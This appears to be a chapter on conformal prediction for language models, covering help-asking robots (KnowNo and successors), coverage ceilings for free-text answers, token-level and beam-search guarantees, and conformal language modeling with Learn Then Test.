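Unlike a multiple-choice exam, a household robot's instruction to "place the bowl in the microwave" comes with no list of options, and there are countless ways to describe the robot's next action. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had a language model write a short list of possible actions, then treated the choice among them as a multiple-choice question. Later work on robots still builds on this method, called KnowNo, though the models they used are long out of date.

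### From an instruction to five options

1. The model reads a description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples, and writes four different actions.
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. The model answers with a single letter, and LAC keeps every option whose letter has a probability above the calibrated cut-off.
4. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right option from the set, or stops the robot if the right one isn't there.

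In Ren and colleagues' example, a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. Putting the plastic bowl in the microwave gets a probability of 0.44, and putting the metal one in gets 0.41. Two options for throwing a bowl away get 0.08 and 0.03. The cut-off is 0.21, so the set contains the first two actions and the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" In another scene, with an apple and a dirty sponge, the robot is told to dispose of "it" because it is rotten. Putting the apple in the compost gets 0.56, and no other option gets more than 0.20. With the same cut-off, the robot would act without asking.

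A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so longer options tend to score lower. Scoring only the option letters avoids this problem. Ren and colleagues tried scoring whole sentences on instructions that were vague about numbers, where option lengths varied most. The prediction sets averaged 4.06 of the five options, and the robot asked for help every time. With letters, the sets averaged 2.17 options and the robot asked 79% of the time.

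If the person always answers correctly, the plan fails only when the right option is missing from the set, so the coverage guarantee is also a guarantee on the success rate. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and made α small enough for the target success rate to hold with 99% confidence over the random draw of those scenarios. For a target error rate of 15%, this requires an α of about 11%.

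Two very different failures count as the same error under the guarantee. If the set contains several options but not the right one, the robot asks for help and the person stops it, so little harm is done. But the robot acts without asking when the set contains a single option, so if that option is wrong, it could put the metal bowl in the microwave.

### Several good actions, and several steps

If someone asks for a soda and there is a Coke and a Sprite on the table, either will do. Here, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable action that the model considers most likely. If the Coke has a probability of 0.5 and the Sprite 0.3, the calibration score is 1 − 0.5. The guarantee is then that the set contains at least one acceptable action. This keeps the sets small and avoids needless questions.

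Tasks with several steps are harder. What the robot sees at step two depends on what it did at step one, so the steps of one task are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks and give each task the score of its worst step. If the right actions in a three-step task have probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, the task's score is 1 − 0.3. They set the threshold from these task scores, and the robot applies it at every step.

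A new task scores at or below the threshold exactly when the right action is in the set at every step. Until the first miss, the robot has acted correctly, with help where needed, and is in the kind of situation that the calibration tasks covered. Later steps may look unfamiliar, but this doesn't matter because the task already counts as a failure. When several actions are acceptable at a step, the person has to choose the one the model ranks highest, because the calibration used the same rule.

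This method doesn't require dividing α by the number of steps. The debate system described earlier could also use it to stop validly at the first singleton, by calibrating on each question's worst score over the four rounds. But long tasks still need high coverage at each step. If misses at different steps were independent, a 75% success rate would require about 91% coverage per step for three steps and 98.6% for twenty.

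The tasks must still be exchangeable, which is less plausible in sequential settings, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another, just as a model calibrated on one exam subject has none on a different subject.

### How often the robots asked

The first experiments used Google's PaLM 2 model and a simulated table with blocks and bowls in three colours, with a success target of 85%. The robot asked for help on 18% of instructions with unusual names for objects, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, 69% of those that were vague about position and 79% of those that were vague about number. Overall, KnowNo stayed closer to the target than any of the alternatives, which included asking the model directly whether it was certain.

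Two further experiments used real robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods by a person's tastes, and the prompt described only some of those tastes. In the other, a mobile robot fetched, stored or threw away objects in an office kitchen. The table compares KnowNo with "Simple Set", which lists the most likely options until their probabilities reach a chosen total, and with a robot that never asks.

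| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Set size | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

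In the kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan often enough but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the robot's movements succeeded about 86% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes the robot can carry it out.

Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to produce the same share of correct plans as KnowNo, which makes the comparison of help rates fair. But Simple Set tuned this way is close to APS, so KnowNo's lower help rate comes mostly from the smaller sets that LAC gives. Conformal calibration helps by finding the right cut-off without trial and error.

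The robots often asked for help. In the sorting experiment, KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of the trials. In the kitchen experiment, the model's first choice was right 62% of the time, so a robot that asked only when that choice was wrong could have reached 87% success by asking on 25% of the tasks. KnowNo asked on 67% of the tasks to reach the same rate. It acted alone on the other 33%, and since 13% of all plans failed, up to 39% of its unaided choices could have been wrong.

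A high success rate can also include lucky guesses. In one example, KnowNo was told to put the soda in the drawer when there were two sodas and two drawers. Its prediction set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. This counted as a success because it happened to be what the person wanted, but Ren and colleagues point out that the model is biased toward top drawers.

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, add that a robot can ask the wrong question. If the instruction is to bring a soda and the robot's prediction set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, the robot asks for help and the task counts as a success, even though an apple is not a soda. They propose separately measuring how often a robot asks about clear instructions, how often it is wrong when it acts alone, and how often its set exactly matches the acceptable actions.

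### A harder test in 2025

In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) first repeated the kitchen test on the original instructions with GPT-3.5 and got similar results, with 79% success and an 85% help rate. They then tried KnowNo on 800 harder kitchen tasks with longer plans and more objects. The target was 80%. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the sets never contained more than one option, and they matched the user's intention in only 2% to 28% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task.

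Overconfidence, which Ivanova and colleagues blame, can't alone explain these figures, because calibration makes the sets larger when a model is overconfident. With 100 calibration tasks, coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a shortfall of more than 50 points means some condition of the theorem did not hold.

The results have several possible explanations. The prompt offered only options A to D, so no set could cover a task if the model had failed to write a good action for it. Calibration accepted any action on a list of possible ones, while the test looked for keywords from the user's actual intention. The scoring may also be faulty, since two simpler methods used the same prompt to have the model write a single action, yet one matched the intention on 69% of the clear tasks and the other on none. The results are better evidence of how easily converting tasks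 to multiple choice can go wrong than of a flaw in conformal prediction.

### When the right action is not on the list

One of the five options is always right, because the fifth, "an option not listed here", is right whenever the other four are wrong. The proof therefore holds for a list that the model wrote itself. The fifth option doesn't identify the missing action, so Ren and colleagues specify that when this option is right and the set contains it, the person supplies the action and the robot continues with it.

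Suppose the model fails to write a good action for 120 of 1,000 instructions, so the right answer for those is the fifth option, "not listed". At 90% coverage, 900 sets contain the right option. If all 120 "not listed" cases are among them, only 780 sets contain a right action that the robot could carry out, and the person has to plan the other 120. Without the fifth option, coverage could not exceed 88% at any threshold. A model that writes four useless actions every time still meets any coverage target, because "not listed" is always right and the person plans everything. The success rate counts a task as completed whether the model or the person supplied the action, so it should come with the share of tasks where the person had to supply it.

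Supplying an action is also harder than picking a letter. The person must notice that none of the suggestions will work, think of an action that will, and describe it in a form the robot can execute. The guarantee assumes that they do this without error.

The fifth option, "not listed", works well only if the model gives it a reasonable probability when the other four are bad. The same model wrote those four, so it may well give one of them a higher probability. If this happens often in calibration, nearly every prediction set will contain "not listed", and the robot will ask for help nearly every time.

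Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) encountered this problem in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. These descriptions, plus "none of the above", are the options, so the list reflects what the robot can do. In one example, a user wants a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", but all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model strongly favours that hole. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list possible meanings of the instruction. One is that the user is left-handed, and the probability of that meaning goes to "none of the above".

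This method also changes how the robot responds to the prediction set. If the set contains only "none of the above", a person takes the controls and corrects the movement, and the robot learns from the correction. If the set contains several options, the robot asks a question in words. Its score requires the set to contain every acceptable option, whereas KnowNo requires only one. This makes the sets larger, but the robot is less likely to guess which drawer someone meant.

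With a target success rate of 85%, the robot placed a cup in the right bin in 17 of 20 trials (85%) with clear instructions and 13 of 20 (65%) with ambiguous ones. After it learned from corrections, its success rate across both types was 85%. On two harder tasks, its final success rate was slightly below the target. The number of trials was small, and the guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct.

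Two other approaches avoid the missing option. In *CoFineLLM* (2025), the robot has a known set of skills, such as moving, turning and picking up, so a program can list the available actions as the options. The paper fine-tunes the model to produce smaller sets so that the robot asks for help less often.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) use no list of options. Their model turns camera images directly into movements, and a second network estimates how far each movement is from what an expert would do. If the estimate is above a cut-off, the robot asks the expert for the movement. To choose the cut-off, they run whole tasks with each candidate and count the failures. A candidate passes if it fails so rarely that the result would be very unlikely if its true failure rate were α. For example, with 100 runs per candidate,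 α = 0.2, ten candidates and a 5% risk of passing a bad one, a cut-off passes with at most 9 failures. They then pick the passing cut-off with which the robot asks for help least often.

This guarantee covers the completed task, including the movements. In simulation, the method met the target in 11 of 12 settings, with the robot asking for help at 14% to 66% of decision points. With one of the models, average success was 62.8% without help, 65.5% with help at random moments and 72.0% with the same amount of help at moments the method chose. The "expert" was another trained program, which had to supply the whole answer whenever the robot asked.

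An exam avoids all this because its author made sure the right answer is on the list. The same answer key also works for every model. When each model writes its own options, someone has to relabel the calibration data whenever the model or the prompt changes. Ren and colleagues took an hour and a half to label 400 scenarios for single steps, and about four hours for whole tasks. Set sizes are also not comparable between models, because a model can get small sets by writing three absurd alternatives to one sensible action.

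Asking for help works for robots largely because the missing information is what the user wants, which the user can tell them. Someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer. If the model returns "an option not listed here", that person can't supply the missing answer and needs an expert or another source. Lists of sampled answers can also omit the correct answer. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) handles this by limiting how low an error rate a user can request.

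## Why the guarantee fails when answers are free text

Ye and colleagues also tested conformal prediction on answers that the models wrote themselves. Each model wrote 20 answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The nonconformity score was an answer's perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the answer's words. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference answer exactly. Every model fell short of the 90% coverage target.

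| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Set size (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | 76.5% | 88.9% | 2.63 |
| Llama-2-13B | 71.8% | 83.9% | 2.40 |
| Qwen-14B | 66.6% | 82.8% | 3.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 64.9% | 78.8% | 3.06 |
| Qwen-7B | 59.4% | 77.9% | 5.02 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57.5% | 78.4% | 6.12 |
| Falcon-7B | 55.7% | 76.5% | 6.27 |

If Ye and colleagues used half of the questions for calibration, as in their other tests, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. That could barely explain Qwen-72B's shortfall and is too small to explain the others. Ye and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to questions for which none of the 20 answers is correct, so even a set containing all 20 misses the correct answer.

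### The coverage ceiling

The 20 sampled answers form a *candidate pool*, and the prediction set is a selection from it. An answer is *admissible* if it passes the test for correctness, which here is exact match. Let π be the share of questions whose pool contains at least one admissible answer. A selection can contain an admissible answer only if the pool does, so

coverage = π × (share of those questions on which the selection keeps an admissible answer) ≤ π.

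This π is the *coverage ceiling*. No score, threshold or number of calibration questions can raise coverage above it. *MiRD* (2026) likewise separates misses into those where sampling produced no admissible answer and those where selection removed every admissible answer. Calibration can reduce only the second kind.

Suppose there are 100 calibration questions, and on 15 of them the model never wrote a correct answer. The user asks for 90% coverage. As *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* points out, those 15 questions have no correct answer to score. The user has two obvious ways to proceed:

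- Give the 15 questions the worst possible score. The threshold is the score with rank ⌈101 × 0.9⌉ = 91, but only 85 questions have an ordinary score. The threshold is therefore the worst possible score, and the method returns every sample for every new question. If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, coverage is about 85%.
- Leave the 15 questions out. The threshold is then the score with rank ⌈86 × 0.9⌉ = 78 among the remaining 85. The sets keep a correct answer on 78/86, or 91%, of the questions where the model wrote one. Over all questions, coverage is about 0.85 × 91% = 77%.

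Neither reaches 90%. A target of 80% would be possible, but only if the selection kept a correct answer on at least 0.80/0.85 ≈ 94% of the questions that have one.

The example also shows that the proof fails at the step from a score at or below the threshold to an answer in the set. The rank argument still holds if missing answers get the worst score, so the new question's score is at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. On a multiple-choice exam, an option is in the set exactly when its score is at or below the threshold. With a candidate pool, the model must also have written the answer. If the ceiling is well above the target, the threshold stays below the worst score, so any answer scoring at or below the threshold must be in the pool. The guarantee then holds, except in rare calibration samples with unusually many failures.

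Ye and colleagues do not say whether they gave calibration questions without a correct sample the worst score or left them out, and their results are consistent with either. If they gave these questions the worst score, the coverage figures in the table are the ceilings, and the sets contain every distinct answer the model wrote. For Falcon-7B, that would mean an average of 6.27 distinct answers in 20 samples, which is plausible. If they left these questions out, the ceiling is the coverage divided by 0.9, which gives 85% for Falcon-7B and almost 99% for Qwen-72B.

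In the second case, the three most accurate models wrote a correct answer on more than 90% of the questions, so better calibration would have reached the target, and their shortfall would come from a mistake in the procedure. The other four models could not have reached 90% in either case.

Newer models have the same problem on harder questions. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) had three recent open models each reword every question five times and answer each version ten times, for a pool of 50 answers per question. Azizi grouped answers with similar meanings and gave the worst score to questions with no correct answer in the pool. The target was again 90%. The table shows the coverage on four collections of factual questions.

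| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |

All twelve figures equal the ceiling measured on the same test questions. Azizi also used two collections of ambiguous questions. Across all six collections, coverage equalled the ceiling in 16 of 18 cases and reached 90% in only two. Each test had about 60 to 150 questions, so the percentages are rough, but that does not affect the match between coverage and ceiling.

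The sets were also small, averaging 1.77 answers for Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, even though almost two-thirds of them did not contain the correct answer. On a multiple-choice exam, a model that does badly gets large sets. With free text, the set can only include answers the model has written, so a model that writes the same wrong answer 50 times gets a set of at most one answer. Set size is then a poor guide to whether the model knows the answer.

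### What remains of the theorem

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem for any collection of possible outputs, which can include all texts rather than just a short list of answers. The prediction set is then every text that scores at or below the threshold, and it contains the reference answer at least 90% of the time.

The prediction set for a free-text answer is hard to write down. Language models build text from tokens, which are words or word fragments. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens, which is too many to score. Scoring one text takes a single pass through the model, so a user who already has a candidate answer can check whether it belongs to the set, but cannot get the full list of answers that do.

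The full set could also be very large. A 20-token text with a perplexity of 2 has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The probabilities of different texts cannot add up to more than 1, so a perplexity threshold of 2 could admit up to about a million texts of that length. The guarantee applies to the complete set, but a sample of 20 or 50 answers contains only a few of these texts.

Free text also lacks a useful version of the multiple-choice fallback, which is to return every option. Returning every possible text would cover the correct answer but give the user no information. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) instead uses a label that stands for every answer the model has not written. If the samples missed the correct answer, a set with this label still counts as covering it. This makes 90% coverage possible again, but someone still has to find the missing answer,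 as with the robot's option "not listed here".

### Who decides what is correct

A program can check a multiple-choice answer by comparing two letters. A free-text answer can be right in many wordings, so someone has to choose a test for which ones to accept. Quach and colleagues call this test an admission function. In their radiology example, it extracts the findings from a generated report and compares them with those in an expert's report. A generated report that includes an edema the expert did not mention fails.

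Conformal prediction then guarantees that the set contains an answer the test accepts. Whether that answer is right depends on the test. In the radiology example, it also depends on which expert wrote the reference report. Quach and colleagues allow for this by treating the admission function as random.

A test that is too strict rejects correct answers, as exact match would reject "the Beatles, from Liverpool" if the reference answer were "the Beatles". These rejections lower the measured ceiling, so part of the shortfall on TriviaQA may come from correct answers worded differently from the reference. This kind of error does not invalidate a guarantee, because the true coverage is at least as high as the measured coverage.

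A correctness test that is too lenient makes the guarantee false. If measured coverage is 90%, but on 5% of the questions the test accepted only wrong answers, true coverage is 85%. Larger sets make this worse because each additional answer is another chance for an error. If the test accepts 2% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of ten wrong answers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Sampling more answers would therefore raise the measured ceiling on coverage even if the model never wrote a correct one.

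Some researchers use a second model to check whether an answer entails the reference answer, meaning the reference follows from it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that such lenient tests can accept incomplete or misleading answers, which weakens the link between the guarantee and actual correctness.

Such errors are hard to rule out, as Azizi's results show. The test combined several measures of word overlap with a measure of similarity in meaning. Azizi had a language model recheck answers that the test rejected, but not all the answers it accepted. Any remaining false acceptances would make the ceilings in the table too high.

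Grouping answers can also introduce errors. Azizi's method groups two answers if a sentence-embedding model rates them as similar enough, so it could group "born in 1912" with "born in 1913". The most frequent answer represents the group, but under the word-based measures, a set counts as correct if any member of a group in it matches the right answer. If users saw only the representatives, some sets could count as correct even though they showed a wrong answer in place of the right one.

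A company that relies on such a guarantee should have people check a random sample of the accepted answers. If they find that the test accepted only wrong answers in about 3% of the sets, the company can subtract 3 percentage points from the stated coverage, plus a margin for sampling error.

### The probability of a text and the probability of its meaning

In a multiple-choice question, all the probability for an option goes to its letter, whereas the probability of a free-text answer is divided among many wordings. Suppose a model assigns 0.30 to "Lyon" and 0.175 to each of four ways of saying "Paris". Paris is more than twice as likely as Lyon overall, but "Lyon" is the most likely single text. A probability cut-off of 0.2 would keep Lyon and drop every version of Paris.

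The natural remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer, but Xu and colleagues consider this intractable because there are endless valid wordings. Counting how many sampled answers share a meaning gives an estimate, which depends on how the answers are grouped and how many are sampled.

Length also distorts the ranking of answers, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities and so shrinks as the text gets longer. An answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.35. A single-token answer with a probability of 0.4 ranks above it, even though every token in the longer answer has a higher probability than that single token.

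Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the N tokens of the answer:

perplexity = exp(−[log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]/N).

Perplexity is 1.11 for the long answer above and 2.5 for the short one, which reverses their order. But predictable padding also lowers perplexity. Suppose the token with a probability of 0.4 is the name the question asked for, and nine tokens with a probability of 0.99 follow it. The perplexity of the whole answer is then also 1.11, although the name is still no more than 40% likely.

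These distortions do less damage than the coverage ceiling because, as on multiple-choice exams, a poor score only makes the sets larger than necessary. Calibration can compensate for a poor score if the pool contains the right answer often enough, but it can't correct for a faulty test of correctness.

Long answers also make the sets harder to use. A reader can compare three exam options at a glance, but five versions of a 200-word medical report add up to 1,000 words, and the guarantee is only that at least one version is probably acceptable. The reader has to work out which one, and that may take as much expertise as writing the report. If two versions differ only in style, the second adds reading time but no information.

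### Guarantees for one token at a time

A language model chooses each token from a finite vocabulary, so several researchers have applied conformal prediction to individual tokens.

A common way to generate text is nucleus sampling. At each step, the model draws the next token at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, often 0.9. In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) tested whether such a group contains the token that actually comes next 90% of the time. They ran OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and found that the group contained that token too rarely, especially where the model seemed most certain.

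Ravfogel and colleagues corrected this with APS, using a separate threshold for each of ten entropy levels so that the correction depended on how certain the model seemed. Standard measures of text quality hardly changed. One rose from 0.920 to 0.933, and another fell from 0.843 to 0.840.

The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeable data, but the tokens of a sentence are not exchangeable, because each depends on those before it. Ravfogel and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the calibration with one random token per sentence. The guarantee applies almost exactly to that version, but it covers only the next token in a text that a person wrote. When the model writes its own text, each prediction follows the model's tokens instead of a person's, unlike in calibration. There is also no reference token for the prediction set to contain.

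Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, tried to make the calibration fit each situation better. Their method works as follows:

1. It runs the model on calibration texts and stores the model's internal state at every token, together with the score of the correct token.
2. For each new token, it finds the 100 stored states most similar to the current one.
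3. It computes a threshold from their scores, with more weight on the closest states.

The method guarantees coverage of 1 − α minus a penalty for how much the stored situations differ from the current one. Nobody can calculate this penalty in practice. Reweighting calibration questions when the exam subject changes has the same weakness.

Ulmer and colleagues tested the method on translation and ordinary web text with a 90% coverage target. They note that coverage cannot be measured while the model writes freely, so they fed it the reference text and checked whether each prediction set contained the next token. In German-to-English translation, coverage was 83% for the smaller of two models and 89% for the larger. On web text it was 94% and 95%. The average set contained between 17% and 25% of the vocabulary, which is thousands of tokens. An earlier method by Ravfogel and colleagues reached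 over 99% coverage in the same tests, but its sets contained 88% to 99% of the vocabulary.

If such sets were much smaller, they could help a human translator who picks each next word from a list. The earlier words would be correct, as they were in calibration, and the translator would make the final choice. When a model draws a random token from the set, no person makes that choice or ensures that the earlier words are correct, and the coverage guarantee does not determine how often the draw is right.

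### From tokens to whole answers

Even if each token's set had exactly 90% coverage, this would not guarantee 90% coverage per answer. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and the set for each contains the right token with a probability of 0.9. If the misses are independent, the chance that all 20 sets contain the right token is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In real text, misses probably cluster in difficult answers, which would raise this figure. It would reach 90% if all the misses fell on the same tenth of the answers, but a user has no guarantee of that.

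The user can divide α by the number of tokens, as with the four rounds of the debate system, to get a guarantee that holds however the misses are distributed. With 20 tokens and α = 0.1, each token gets an α of 0.005, so each set must contain the right token 99.5% of the time. The sets in the translation tests were already very large at lower coverage.

Scoring each calibration answer by its worst token, as Ren and colleagues did with the steps of robot tasks, avoids dividing α among the tokens. At least 90% of new reference answers would then pass the threshold at every token. But the set for the whole answer would contain every sequence whose tokens all pass. With only three possible tokens at each of 20 steps, the guarantee would still hold, but the set could contain 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, texts, which is too many for anyone to read.

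In *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2023) applied conformal prediction to beam search, which builds several answers in parallel. At each step, ordinary beam search extends all its partial answers by one token and keeps a fixed number of the most probable ones. Deutschmann and colleagues developed two versions with a guarantee for the whole answer and tested them on adding two numbers and on predicting the product of a chemical reaction, written as a string of symbols. Both tasks have one correct string per question, so no judge is needed to decide whether an answer is correct.

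The first version runs an ordinary beam search, then selects from the results. It calibrates only on questions where the beam contains the correct string. For chemical reactions, a beam of five strings contained the correct one 64.1% of the time. With α = 0.05, the selection kept it in 94.9% of those cases, so overall coverage was 60.8%. This calculation uses the coverage ceiling formula, with a beam in place of random samples. A beam of ten raised the ceiling from 64.1% to only 69.9%.

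Deutschmann and colleagues guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α times a lower confidence limit for the share of questions whose beam contains the correct string. A user can't choose the overall coverage in advance because the beam limits it.

The second version has no fixed beam size. At each step, it keeps every partial answer that passes a threshold for that length. It sets each threshold using the calibration answers that passed all earlier thresholds. The correct string stays in the beam until it fails a threshold, and after L steps the coverage is at least (1 − α)^L. Unlike in nucleus sampling, the calibration examples are whole questions, so dependence between tokens does not invalidate this bound.

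| Task | Coverage per step | Guarantee for the answer | Measured coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 5 steps | 95% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| Addition, 5 steps | 99% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 |
| Reactions, 50 steps | 99% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |
| Reactions, 50 steps | 99.5% | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |

A fixed pool of candidates does not limit coverage in this version, and on reactions it achieved higher coverage than was possible with the beam of ten. But raising coverage from 69% to 81% increased the average set from 4 strings to 47, and many sets had more than 100. A 90% guarantee over 50 steps would require 99.8% coverage per step, which Deutschmann and colleagues did not try. The user must also set a maximum answer length in advance. If the maximum is too short, the method fails on long answers, and if it is too long, the guarantee for short answers is weaker than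 necessary.

For short answers, one threshold on the probability of the whole string would avoid the loss at each step. Suppose calibration sets this threshold at 0.001. Adding tokens never raises a text's probability, so a search can drop every partial answer below 0.001 without losing any member of the prediction set. At most 1,000 partial answers of the same length can reach that threshold, so the search can feasibly find the complete set, and the ordinary 90% guarantee applies to the whole reference string. If the threshold is one in a billion, as it may be for long answers or a weak model, the search becomes impractical.

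These searches all look for one particular string. Deutschmann and colleagues recommend theirs mainly for scientific problems, where each question has a single correct sequence, and consider it less suitable for ordinary language. Someone who asks a trivia question would accept any wording of the right answer, and a search could fill its beam with hundreds of versions of the same wrong answer.

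## Sampling until the set is good enough: conformal language modeling

Quach and colleagues let the model write whole answers, one at a time, and used calibration questions to decide when it should stop. Any answer that passes the admission function counts, so the model doesn't have to produce a particular string. They call the method conformal language modeling, although its guarantee comes from a related technique, Learn Then Test, and not from the rank argument behind ordinary conformal prediction.

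### Three thresholds

The method builds a set for each question as follows:

1. The model samples an answer.
2. If the answer's quality score is below λ₂, the method discards it.
3. If the answer's similarity to any answer already in the set is above λ₁, the method discards it as a repeat.
4. Otherwise the answer joins the set.
5. If the confidence score of the whole set is at least λ₃, sampling stops. If not, the method returns to step 1, up to a maximum of 20 samples.

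The quality score is the model's probability for the answer, adjusted for length. ROUGE-L measures similarity by the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Quach and colleagues tried three measures of confidence in the set: the number of samples drawn so far, the highest quality score in the set, and the sum of the quality scores.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", λ₂ is 0.1, λ₃ is 0.9, and the set's confidence is the sum of the quality scores. The model first writes "Sydney", which scores 0.40, and the method adds it to the set. The model writes "Sydney" again, and the method drops the repeat. "Perth" scores 0.05, which is below λ₂, so the method rejects it. "Canberra" scores 0.55 and raises the sum to 0.95, which is above λ₃, so sampling stops after four samples with two answers in the set.

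If every sample had the same known chance p of being right, the user could calculate how many to draw. For p = 0.3, the probability that k independent samples are all wrong is 0.7ᵏ. This is 0.118 for six samples and 0.082 for seven, so seven are enough for α = 0.1. In general, the number is ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

Real questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the chance that a single sample is right is 0.55 on half of the questions and 0.05 on the other half. The average is still 0.3, but seven samples now contain a right answer on only 65% of the questions, and reaching 90% takes 32 samples per question. The user doesn't know these chances either, so the stopping rule has to come from calibration.

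### Testing each setting

Ordinary conformal prediction finds a single threshold by ranking scores. This method doesn't carry over to three thresholds, partly because raising a threshold doesn't always move coverage in the same direction. For example, raising λ₂ can lower coverage by removing a right answer from the set. It can also increase coverage by removing a wrong answer that would have ended the sampling, since the model may then write a right one.

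Learn Then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed for problems of this kind, treats the choice of thresholds as a series of statistical tests. Each setting of the three thresholds comes with the hypothesis that it misses more than a share α of all questions. A user may adopt the setting only if the calibration questions reject that hypothesis. If the setting misses m of n calibration questions, the p-value is

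p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ m),

the chance of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly α.

Suppose a setting misses 12 of 100 calibration questions and the user tolerates a miss rate of 20%. The p-value is then 0.025, because a setting with a true miss rate of 20% would miss 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and a worse setting would do so even less often. If the user accepts a 5% risk of adopting a bad setting (δ = 0.05), this one passes. A setting with 13 misses would also pass, with a p-value of 0.047, but one with 14 would not.

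Ten values for each threshold give 1,000 combinations to test, and some bad ones would pass by luck. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. Each p-value would then have to be at most 0.00005, which allows only 5 misses in 100.

Quach and colleagues avoid most of this loss with fixed sequence testing. They order the settings from most to least promising, test each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can pass a bad setting only if it passes the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most 5%. The order must not depend on the questions used for the tests, so they choose it using a separate part of the calibration data. They also use that part to drop every setting that another setting beats on both coverage and efficiency.

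If several settings pass, Quach and colleagues pick the one that best combines small sets with few excess samples, which are samples drawn after the first admissible answer. They can reuse the same calibration questions for this choice because the 5% risk covers all the passing settings together.

### The guarantee

If some setting passes, the method guarantees that

P( P(the set contains at least one admissible answer | calibration data) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

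The inner probability is the coverage on new questions once the thresholds are fixed, and the outer probability is over draws of the calibration data. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibrations would give either thresholds with at least 80% coverage or no thresholds.

The multiple-choice guarantee is weaker in this respect because it averages over calibration draws. With 100 calibration questions and α = 0.2, the ordinary conformal threshold is the 81st smallest score, which leaves 19 calibration questions uncovered. If no scores are tied, true coverage then has a 46% chance of being below 80%. Learn Then Test allows at most 13 misses, which brings that chance below 5% but makes the sets larger, since coverage would average about 86%. With 3,000 calibration questions, average coverage would need to exceed 80% by only about one percentage point.

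With a single threshold, a user of ordinary conformal prediction can get the same protection by using the Beta distribution to choose a smaller α. Learn Then Test extends this protection to several thresholds at once.

The multiple-choice guarantee is stronger in other respects. It covers the one correct option and can always be met by returning the full list. It also requires only exchangeability, whereas the binomial test requires independent questions from the same source and so can't be used for successive turns of a conversation.

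### X-rays, news and trivia

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with at most 20 samples per question and δ = 0.05. The models they used are small and old by current standards, so the set sizes are a poor guide to what a current model would need.

| Task | Model | An answer is admissible if |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | a labelling program finds the same result as in a radiologist's report for all 14 conditions |
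| News summaries | T5-XL | its ROUGE-L overlap with a human summary is at least 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-13B | it matches a reference answer exactly, ignoring case, articles and punctuation |

The three admission functions differ greatly in what they check. Unlike exact match, word overlap hardly tests whether the facts are right, so a summary that named the wrong winner of a game could easily pass.

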